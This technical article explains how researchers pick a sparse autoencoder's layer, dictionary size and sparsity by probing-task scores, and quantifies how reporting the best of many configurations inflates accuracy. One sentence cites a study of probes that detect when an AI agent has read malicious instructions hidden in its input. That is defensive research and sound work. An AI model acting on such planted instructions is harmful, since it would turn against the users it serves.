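# Choosing a sparse autoencoder's layer, dictionary size and sparsity by downstream task accuracy

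## Sparse autoencoders, probing tasks and the settings a researcher must pick

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and the directions in an SAE's dictionary tend to be easier to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found some directions that were active only on apostrophes, and others only on full stops or line breaks.

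Training an SAE requires text and a language model to run on it, but no labels. The researcher must still choose which layer of the model to use, how large the dictionary should be, how many directions may be active at once and when to stop training. One obvious way is to try several SAEs on a task with known answers and keep the one that scores highest. This requires labels, though, and the method's appeal is that it doesn't need them. If the same labelled examples are then used to compute the published result, that result will also be too high.

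### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, the activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the vector holds 4,096 numbers. An SAE takes one such vector, x, and applies an encoder and then a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the standard version as

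h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_E, adds a constant vector b_E and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that ReLU does. Its output h has one entry for each item in the dictionary. Such an item is a latent, and its entry in h is the latent's activation on that token. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction, a column of W_D, and adds up the results (plus a constant, b_D) to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small on average:

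‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. This penalty matters because the dictionary has many more latents than the vector has dimensions. In *Llama Scope* (2024), by He, Shu and colleagues, the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 or 131,072 latents. Without the penalty, an SAE that large could copy x by keeping thousands of latents slightly active, and their activations would be no easier to interpret than x itself.

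L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Raising λ lowers L0, but researchers can't tell in advance what L0 a given λ will produce, so they train an SAE, measure its L0 and adjust λ. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six values between 20 and 640, and warn that SAEs trained with a penalty may miss the target. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, identify another problem with the penalty, which is that it pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. They use a TopK rule instead. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖².

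Google's SAEs use another design, JumpReLU, in which each latent stays at zero below its own threshold. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trains these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations. In all of these designs, the researcher sets the number that controls sparsity.

### What the training loss leaves open

Besides sparsity, a researcher must pick a layer, which determines the vectors the SAE receives, and a site within that layer. The site can be the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP step after it, or the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they judged, sensibly, that it should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

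Dictionary size, also called width, is the number of latents. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), smaller dictionaries tend to capture coarse, widely reused latents, while larger ones tend to capture more specific concepts. A small dictionary might have one latent for sport where a large one has separate latents for basketball and baseball.

The researcher must also pick a checkpoint, which is a copy of the SAE's weights saved at some point in training. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated six, from the untrained SAE to one trained on 500 million tokens. The random seed sets the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in seed can end with different dictionaries. A configuration is one combination of layer, dictionary size, L0, checkpoint and seed.

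Researchers can't choose λ by training many configurations and keeping the one with the lowest loss, because λ is part of the loss and a smaller λ lowers the total more or less automatically. Comparing reconstruction error alone doesn't help either, since the error falls as more latents become active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives measurements for four of Google's SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with error defined as the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction misses.

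| Dictionary size | L0 | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 41 | 24.5% |
| 16k | 82 | 20.6% |
| 64k | 38 | 21.3% |
| 64k | 72 | 17.7% |

Doubling L0 or quadrupling the dictionary size lowers the reconstruction error. A researcher who went by error would keep moving towards the largest dictionary and the least sparse setting, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. Error doesn't show which layer to use either. With 16k latents and an L0 just under 40, the SAE at layer 6 leaves 22.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 29.0% at layer 22. Layer 6 is evidently easier to reconstruct, but that doesn't show whether it represents the concept a researcher is looking for.

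Gao and colleagues argue that even at a fixed, low L0, errors are not comparable across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. They note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent can reconstruct every vector perfectly, because its dictionary contains a direction for every vector that could occur. Such an SAE would beat every real one on sparsity and error, but it would be useless, since naming the active latent only restates the vector.

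Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the statement. This lack of consensus is a large part of why researchers turn to tasks with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues list "selecting the best SAE for a particular task" among the uses of their benchmark, and they found that no single L0 was best for every task. So choosing an SAE by task is reasonable, but there are problems with how people do it.

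### A sparse probe, step by step

The task is often a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label. If it does well, the activations carry information about that label. A k-sparse probe may use only k of an SAE's latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran such probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. One task was to tell from an athlete's name whether the athlete plays basketball, with Jimmy Butler as a positive example and Steve Balboni as a negative one. The procedure goes like this:

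1. Run the language model on every name and save the activation vector of the last token at the chosen layer. By that token the model has processed the whole name.
2. Pass each vector through the SAE's encoder. Every name now has a list of 16,384 or more latent activations, nearly all of them zero.
3. On the training examples, compute each latent's average activation over the basketball players and its average over everyone else. Rank the latents by the absolute difference between the two averages and keep the top k.
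4. Fit a logistic regression on those k activations. This assigns each latent a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is yes.
5. Score the fitted probe on held-out examples, which played no part in steps 3 and 4.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly use k = 16 and k = 128. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 tasks and focus on k = 1, which tests whether a single latent matches the concept. They average over all the tokens in a text instead of using only the last one. For each of 61 tasks, Gao and colleagues fit a separate one-latent probe to every latent in the dictionary and record the best result, without ranking the latents first.

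For step 5, Kantamneni and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. For example, a test set of three basketball players and two other athletes has six pairs of one basketball player and one other athlete. If the probe gives the basketball player the higher score in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking yields 1. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of correct answers, AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold that separates yes from no.

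A high AUC does not by itself show that the SAE helped, because the same information may be just as easy to extract without one. The baseline is therefore a probe trained on the raw activation vectors of the same examples.

Researchers split labelled data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing between options, and a test set used only for the final score. Logistic regression, for example, has a setting for the strength of its penalty on large weights. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. When they had more than 128 labelled training examples, they set aside a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, they used cross-validation, which means splitting the examples into six parts, training on five, scoring on the sixth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring. With three or fewer, they had too few to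 set any aside, so they used the score on the training examples themselves.

So labels are used to rank the latents, fit the probe, and choose the SAE configuration. Ranking and fitting use the training set and are clearly supervised. The supervision in choosing a configuration is easier to miss because it happens outside the five steps. A researcher who runs the whole procedure on forty SAEs and reports the best one has used labels to select an SAE, even though none were used to train it. If the researcher selects it by its test-set score, that score is also biased upward, because choosing the highest of forty noisy scores favors SAEs that scored well partly by chance.

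### How many configurations are on offer

Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 to produce Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that anyone can download. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Most layers have SAEs in two dictionary sizes, but layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B have them in seven, doubling from about 16,000 latents to about a million.

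Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for a single model, covering 32 layers, four positions within each layer and two sizes. At one of the four positions, the dictionaries are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the MLP step's output from its input. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, has 544 SAEs, covering every layer of seven models at two settings each. For two of the seven models, the only settings are a 32k dictionary with an L0 of 50 and a 128k dictionary with an L0 of 100. If the larger dictionary scores better on those models, a researcher can't tell whether size or sparsity made the difference.

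Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest, has 26 layers (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, 2026). On the residual stream, every layer gets two dictionary sizes at two L0 targets, and four selected layers also get a sweep of four sizes at three targets. The base version therefore has 26 × 4 + 4 × 12, or about 150, residual-stream SAEs. SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs bring the total above 400. McDougall and colleagues also supply SAEs trained with extra random seeds for one combination of size and L0 in each sweep.

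The makers give only loose advice. On the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one of the download repositories, they recommend 64k or 256k latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60, but add that the best L0 may vary with the use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 256k size for most people but says that 16k and 64k may also be useful. A researcher who follows this advice and looks only at the four selected layers still has around a dozen candidates.

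Testing them all takes little time. Karvonen and colleagues found that running their full set of sparse probing tasks on one SAE with 16k latents took about three minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after a 15-minute setup that later runs can reuse. At that rate, testing a hundred SAEs would take a little over five hours, though larger dictionaries would take longer. For a logistic-regression baseline, the researcher picks only a layer and a penalty strength, with no dictionary size, L0, checkpoint or SAE seed to vary.

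## Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a researcher probes for one concept with 50 SAEs, covering five layers, two dictionary sizes and five L0 values. Suppose also that none of these choices matters, so every probe has a true accuracy of 0.85, meaning it would be right on 85% of an unlimited supply of new examples. If the researcher scores all 50 probes on 300 test examples and reports the highest score, that score will almost certainly be above 0.85.

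### Fifty equally good configurations

Each score is the true accuracy plus a sampling error, which depends on which 300 examples ended up in the test set. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.85 gets 255 of them right on average, but 249 or 261 would be nothing unusual. For true accuracy p and n test examples, the standard deviation of the error is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/300) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The same reasoning works for AUC, though σ then has a different formula.

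The error in a single probe's score does no harm on average, since it raises the score about as often as it lowers it. But the highest of 50 scores tends to be too high. The probes are equally good, so their scores differ only in their errors, and the probe with the largest upward error gets the top score, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument for why the best of many scores is almost always too high. If each of K independent scores has an even chance of exceeding the true value, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five scores and practically certain for 50.

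The size of the excess depends on m(K), the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

m(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

φ(x) is the density of a draw at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. A draw at x is the largest if the other K − 1 all fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)^(K−1). Any of the K draws could be the largest, so there is a factor of K in front.

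*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the largest and smallest of K draws, which by symmetry is twice m(K). Halving those values gives an m(K) of 0.56 for K = 2, 1.16 for K = 5, 1.54 for K = 10, 2.25 for K = 50 and 2.51 for K = 100. For other values of K, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates m(K) as (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.04 for K = 500.

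If the 50 errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's error averages σ × m(50), or 2.1 × 2.25 ≈ 4.6 points. The researcher would report an accuracy of about 0.90 for a probe whose true accuracy is 0.85.

The best score's inflation grows fastest over the first few configurations. Trying five already produces half the inflation of trying 50, and trying 500 produces only about a third more than trying 50.

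### Shared test examples

Independent errors are not realistic here, because all 50 probes face the same 300 examples. If the test set happens to contain many obscure athletes, every score drops, and a drop that all the probes share doesn't help any of them win. To allow for this, write the error of configuration i as

e_i = σ(√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · U_i)

where C is a standard normal variable common to all configurations and the U_i are independent ones, one for each configuration. Every error still has standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. C adds the same amount to every score, so it has no influence on which one is highest, and it averages zero. That leaves

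expected excess = σ √(1 − ρ) · m(K)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives the general version, which derives the averages and variances of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from those of uncorrelated ones.

A correlation between errors is hard to picture, but it translates into something a researcher can count. If two probes both have true accuracy p, the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right is

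d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

On a yes-or-no task, d is the fraction of examples on which two probes give different answers. In the running example, two probes would disagree on about 77 of the 300 examples at ρ = 0, 38 at ρ = 0.5 and 8 at ρ = 0.9. In terms of d, the excess is √(d/2n) · m(K), so an average disagreement rate is enough to estimate it roughly.

The table gives the expected excess of the best of 50 scores in percentage points, for test sets of three sizes.

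| Test examples | σ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,945 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Where a real set of SAEs falls in this table depends on how alike they are. Two SAEs probably lead to nearly the same answers if they come from the same layer and have neighbouring L0 values, but not if they come from distant layers, so using a single ρ for all pairs is a simplification. The effect of the test set's size is more certain. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) analyses K equally good models scored on one shared set and finds that the excess in the average score shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labelled examples.

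Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it matters whether all settings are scored on the same questions. They ran one language model in eight settings, which differed in the prompt and in how randomly the model picked its words, on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used each setting's accuracy on all 4,000 as its "true" accuracy, then repeatedly drew small test sets from those questions and recorded the best score each time. When all eight settings were scored on the same 64 questions, the best score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best setting. When the 64 questions were split so that each setting got eight, the excess was 18.9 points, because each score was noisier and the errors were no longer correlated.

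They also checked the assumption that errors are normal. In the case with 64 shared questions, a normal model with the same correlations predicted almost exactly the excess they found. Over all their experiments, which included small image and medical datasets, the actual excess was typically about 0.9 times the prediction, and the prediction improved with more test examples. With very few examples, the normal model could overstate the excess as much as sixteenfold. For instance, when every candidate was more than 95% accurate and was tested on its own eight examples, the model predicted an excess of nearly 8 points, but the actual excess was a little over 2. So the formula probably overstates the bias for a probing task that is nearly solved and has few test examples.

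The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes all 50 configurations in advance. If the researcher uses earlier results to choose later configurations, the best score can overstate accuracy by even more.

### A search with nothing to find

Varma and Simon showed the effect in a case where every option was worthless. They studied classifiers that diagnose patients from gene activity, where datasets have thousands of measurements per patient but very few patients. Two published methods prompted the study. One method's developers had used the test error to choose a setting, and the other's had reported the lowest error found during tuning, with no separate test set.

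Varma and Simon simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. Both classes had the same distribution, so no classifier could do better than guess, and the true error rate was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error found. It averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the lowest error was over 20 points below the true rate.

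Every one of these error rates came from samples that the classifier had not been trained on, but the final error rate was still too low because the same samples were also used to choose the best setting. Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation as a remedy. They set one sample aside, ran the whole search on the other 39, tested the resulting classifier on the sample they had set aside, and repeated this for all 40. For shrunken centroids, the estimated error rate was 54.2%, which is slightly too high. They attributed this to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

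*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating "cross-validatory choice" from "cross-validatory assessment" in 1974.

### One choice for all tasks, or one for each

Probing studies usually report an average over many tasks, and it matters a great deal whether the researcher chooses the best configuration for each task and then averages, or averages first and then chooses one configuration. Suppose there are 113 tasks (the number Kantamneni and colleagues used), that each has its own 300 test examples, and that all 50 configurations are again equally good on every task.

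One option is to average each configuration's scores over the 113 tasks and keep the configuration with the highest average. The errors on different tasks are independent, so averaging divides their standard deviation by √113, or about 10.6, and the excess shrinks by the same factor. The excess falls from 4.6 points to 0.4 at ρ = 0 and from 1.5 points to 0.14 at ρ = 0.9, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

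The other option is to pick the best configuration separately for each task and then average the 113 winning scores. Each score contains the full excess of about 1.5 points, so the average does too. Averaging cancels errors only when some are positive and others negative, and the errors from choosing the maximum tend to be positive.

Averaging arguably makes the problem worse, because it makes the inflated result look more precise. The average of the winning scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so an inflation of 1.5 points would be statistically significant under any ordinary test.

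Several real tasks may draw on the same texts, in which case their errors are related and a single choice for all tasks helps by less than a factor of ten. Choosing separately for each task can also be justified, since Karvonen and colleagues found that no single L0 was best for all of their tasks. Some of the gain from choosing per task would then be real, but the winning scores alone don't show how much.

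### Unequal search budgets

Inflation matters more when it affects one side of a comparison more than the other. It is usually larger for SAE probes than for a baseline on raw activations, because an SAE has more settings to vary. Suppose a researcher tries 50 SAE configurations and five versions of the baseline, then reports the best of each by test score. If every option has a true accuracy of 0.85 and the test set has 300 examples, the inflation in percentage points is as follows.

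| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 SAE configurations | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Best of 5 baselines | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Unearned lead of the SAE | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Using the same test examples for both methods makes the difference between their scores less noisy but does not remove the lead, because the expected difference is still the SAE's average excess minus the baseline's. Choosing settings separately for each task leaves the whole lead in the average over tasks, whereas making a single choice for all 113 tasks cuts it to less than a tenth of a point at ρ = 0.9. If the researcher tunes the baseline on validation data but picks the SAE by test score, the lead grows to the SAE's full average excess of 1.5 points.

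Giving both sides the same number of tries makes the comparison fair only if the options on each side differ from one another to the same degree. Five penalty strengths for a logistic regression may produce almost identical answers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.99, the best of the five would be inflated by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for five SAEs whose errors had a correlation of 0.9. The SAE would then gain a lead of about half a point from selection alone.

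### When some configurations really are better

The bias is largest when every configuration is equally good, as assumed so far. De la Pena and colleagues prove that real differences in quality can only reduce it. A configuration that is clearly better than the rest will get the highest score whether its error is positive or negative, so its error averages zero.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for the overestimate that results from choosing among three options whose scores have independent errors. They express both the overestimate and the gap between the options' true values in standard deviations of the error.

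| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler originally reported a bias of 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation. The correct figure is 0.54, so the bias shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than they first reported.

For SAEs that share a test set, gaps in true accuracy should be measured in units of σ√(1 − ρ), the part of the error that differs between configurations. With 300 test examples and ρ = 0.9, this unit is about 0.65 points. Three SAEs that were truly 2 points apart would then be about three units apart, and the bias would be negligible. With independent errors, the same 2 points would be only one unit, and well over half of the bias would remain. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments,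 reports the same pattern in simulations. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and correcting for it was typically unnecessary when one option was clearly ahead.

With 50 configurations of varying quality, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. The split depends on reliability, which is *Decision System Engineering*'s term for the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the part of the error that differs between them has a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The reliability is 1/(1 + 0.65²), or about 0.7. On average, the winner scores 2.7 points above a typical configuration. About 70% of that lead is real, so the true gain in accuracy is 1.9 points, and the winner's score overstates it by 0.8.

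If the errors were independent instead, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the reliability would drop to 0.19. The winner would seem 5.2 points better than a typical configuration, but only 1 point of that would be real.

So a score can be badly inflated even when the choice based on it is sensible. In the first of these two cases, the best of the 50 configurations would on average be 2.2 points better than a typical one, so choosing by a noisy score loses only about 0.4 points. Viakhirev and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro. With 64 shared questions, the setting they picked was on average only 0.44 points worse than the best one, but its reported score was about 3.5 points above its true accuracy. Choosing by score was therefore a reasonable way to find a good setting, but quoting that score as the setting's accuracy would mislead readers.

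One of their experiments compares small networks that recognise handwritten digits and differ only in their random seed, which is close to a case of pure luck. Even these networks differed somewhat in true accuracy, so most, but not all, of the best seed's apparent advantage was luck.

### How large the bias is on real data

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the bias on 13 standard datasets. They evaluated kernel ridge regression, a classifier with just two settings to tune, in two ways. In the first, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then ran cross-validation with those settings fixed, as they had seen published studies do. In the second, they tuned the settings separately in each round of cross-validation, so the held-out examples didn't influence the settings.

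The first way gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. The differences between good classifiers are often smaller than this bias. On the breast cancer dataset, where the bias was 1.19 points, three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot had tuned properly were within about 0.2 points of each other. Evaluating any one of them carelessly would have made it the clear winner. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports gaps of a similar size for modern neural networks, about 0.1 to 2.8 points.

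Cawley and Talbot also tested whether tuning produces good choices, using artificial data for which they could compute the true error. They tuned a classifier step by step on samples of 64 examples. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly began to rise, because the later steps were fitting chance features of the sample.

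A larger search can therefore lead to a worse choice, which could not happen in the example of 50 equally good SAEs. On a dataset about heart disease, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all 13 inputs with a version that had a separate setting for each input. The second version can reproduce the first by making all 13 settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It reached a better value on the criterion used for tuning, but its error rate on test data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version. An optimiser could adjust these continuous settings freely, which leaves far more room to overfit the tuning criterion than choosing from a list of 50 SAEs does. Still, adding mostly poor configurations to such a list raises the chance that a poor one will get the best score by luck.

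Choosing settings on more data helps with both problems. When Cawley and Talbot used a separate validation set of 64 examples, the chosen settings were usually good but sometimes far from the best. Even when the choice was good, the validation error was strongly biased, and they warn against using it to estimate performance. With 256 examples, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

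They also found that a flawed evaluation can favour some methods more than others. In one popular shortcut, researchers tuned a method on the first five of 100 random splits of a dataset and used the median settings for all 100. On the heart dataset, this lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points but that of a rival classifier by only 0.3. Kernel ridge regression had a statistically significant advantage on five of the 13 datasets. Reuse of test examples explains only part of this, since the shortcut also lowered error rates in a simulation without any reuse. Taking the median of five tunings smooths out bad ones, so the methods with the least reliable tuning gained the most.

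## What layer, dictionary size, sparsity, checkpoint and seed do to task accuracy

Selection bias shrinks as the real differences between configurations grow, so the harm from picking an SAE on its test score depends on how much each setting changes accuracy. The layer can change it a lot, although the best layer varies by task. Dictionary size, L0, checkpoint and seed usually affect probing scores much less, and many of the differences are no larger than the noise.

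### Layer

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on the raw activations of nine language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for 24 text classification tasks. They did not use SAEs, but their results matter for SAEs because an SAE's features can only contain information that is in the activations at its layer.

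The residual stream 60% of the way through the model did better than the residual stream at the final layer, but only by about half a point when averaged over all tasks and models. On single tasks the difference was often much larger, even after averaging over the nine models.

| Task | Final layer | 60% depth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish review sentiment | 44.3% | 53.2% | +8.9 |
| Bulgarian review sentiment | 50.2% | 56.3% | +6.1 |
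| Gujarati news topics | 77.2% | 77.4% | +0.2 |
| Korean sarcasm | 61.3% | 57.9% | −3.4 |
| Tweet topics | 66.9% | 62.2% | −4.7 |
| Italian case law | 54.8% | 49.4% | −5.4 |

These differences are unlikely to be mostly noise, because they follow the type of task. All eight sentiment tasks gained at least 2 points from the earlier layer, while none of the other 16 tasks gained more than 1.3. A researcher who chooses a layer for each task can therefore expect real gains, though the winning layers' scores will overstate them.

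The site within a layer also mattered. At 60% depth, Odonnat and colleagues gained about two more points by reading the activations just after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP, instead of reading the residual stream. Using the best combination of layer and site for each model gained between 2.0 and 4.1 points. They call this an "oracle" gain because identifying the best combination requires the test scores. Using that normalisation step at 60% depth for every model recovered 86% of the oracle gain on average. They derived this rule from the same test results, but luck can explain little of its success because they applied a single rule to 216 pairs of model and task.

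Other recent sweeps also found that the best layer varies by task, and some found long ranges of layers with similar accuracy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three tasks about the written reasoning of one 42-layer model. Accuracy peaked at layer 28 on one task (86.2%) and at layer 23 on another (75.3%). On the third, it stayed near 80% from layer 10 to layer 25. With 2,000 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the best of those sixteen layers could easily have come out ahead by chance.

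*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports a similar flat stretch for probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On a task with four possible answers, linear probes at layers 3 to 7 had average accuracies between 0.693 and 0.701. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.008, which is as large as that whole range. Layer 8 stood out more clearly at 0.718. The seeds changed only the probe's starting weights and the order of its training data, so the 0.008 doesn't include variation from the choice of test examples. With 720 independent examples, that variation alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, although much of it would cancel when comparing layers tested on the same examples.

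*Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that when accuracy is close to its ceiling at many layers, ties decide which layer ranks first. When it had to name a single layer, the paper used the earliest one within 0.5 points of the maximum. It also found that the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one where the information matters most to the model. In a small model doing a bracket-matching task, removing the direction the probe had found from the activations did great damage at layer 19 and almost none at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

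The best layer also differs between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes that detect whether an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in its input. Across eight models, probe performance peaked at different depths, with a broad plateau in some models and a narrow peak in others. The authors found each peak on the held-out evaluation set, and they note that the resulting scores describe the strongest signal in the model, not how well a procedure for choosing layers would perform.

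Two studies found different best layers, even though both probed Gemma Scope SAEs at the same three depths of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got slightly better results from middle layers than from early or late ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores rose towards the later layers. The two studies used different tasks, and Gallifant and colleagues' were detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. They also gave their classifier all of the SAE's latents, whereas Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most five. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so the best layer in one study may not be the best in another.

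### Dictionary size and L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs to study the effects of dictionary size and sparsity. The SAEs covered seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Each was trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order.

SAEBench scores an SAE on eight metrics. Besides sparse probing, they include loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Automated interpretability tests whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict from that description where the latent will be active. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on something irrelevant, such as gender when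 the task is to identify profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class.

| Metric | Larger dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| SCR | Worse for most designs | Often best at moderate values |
| TPP | Worse for most designs | Better |
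| Sparse probing | Little difference | Little difference, sometimes best at moderate values |

A researcher can justify almost any dictionary size or L0 by choosing a metric that favors it. SCR and TPP are closely related, but TPP scores were highest at L0 values above 400 and SCR scores were not. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Sparse probing scores varied little across SAE designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Gao and colleagues had already called their own probing metric "quite noisy", even though it averaged over 61 tasks. Every SAE still clearly beat a baseline probe limited to the same number of individual entries of the activation vector, which scored 0.65.

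Choosing an SAE by small differences on one task can also lead to one that is worse for most other purposes. The best SAEs on one-latent probing were ReLU SAEs, the standard design, with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. That is less sparse than researchers usually want, and other designs beat the ReLU SAEs on five of the eight metrics.

Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result for dictionary size on their 113 tasks. Smaller dictionaries did slightly better on average, but the trend was almost flat. A higher L0 seemed to help, perhaps because their probes could use many more latents.

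Dictionary size, L0 and layer also interact, so tuning them one at a time may miss the best combination. In a December 2024 post about an early version of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues reported that larger dictionaries were always worse for sparse probing in early layers of Gemma 2 2B, while results in later layers were mixed. The best L0 also varied considerably between layers. They have since revised some findings from that post after changing how they trained their SAEs, so the exact pattern may not hold.

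*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a reason why size and L0 depend on each other. Its authors built artificial activations from features they knew, so they could check what each latent had learned. When L0 was too low or too high, the SAE mixed correlated features together in the same latent. The right L0 was lower for a small dictionary, because a small dictionary tracks fewer features and so should have fewer latents active at a time. Comparing two sizes at the same L0 can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. (The paper also proposes a way to find a suitable L0 without labels.)

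### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can make a sparse probe worse through feature splitting, in which narrow latents, such as those for basketball and baseball, replace a broad one for sport. Suppose the task is to recognise texts about sport, which make up half of the test set. If the basketball latent is active on 40% of the sport texts and no others, a probe that uses only this latent gets 70% of the test set right. The larger SAE may still contain all the information the task needs, but spread over several latents, so a probe with more latents can recover some of the loss. But for a task about basketball, the larger SAE would have the advantage.

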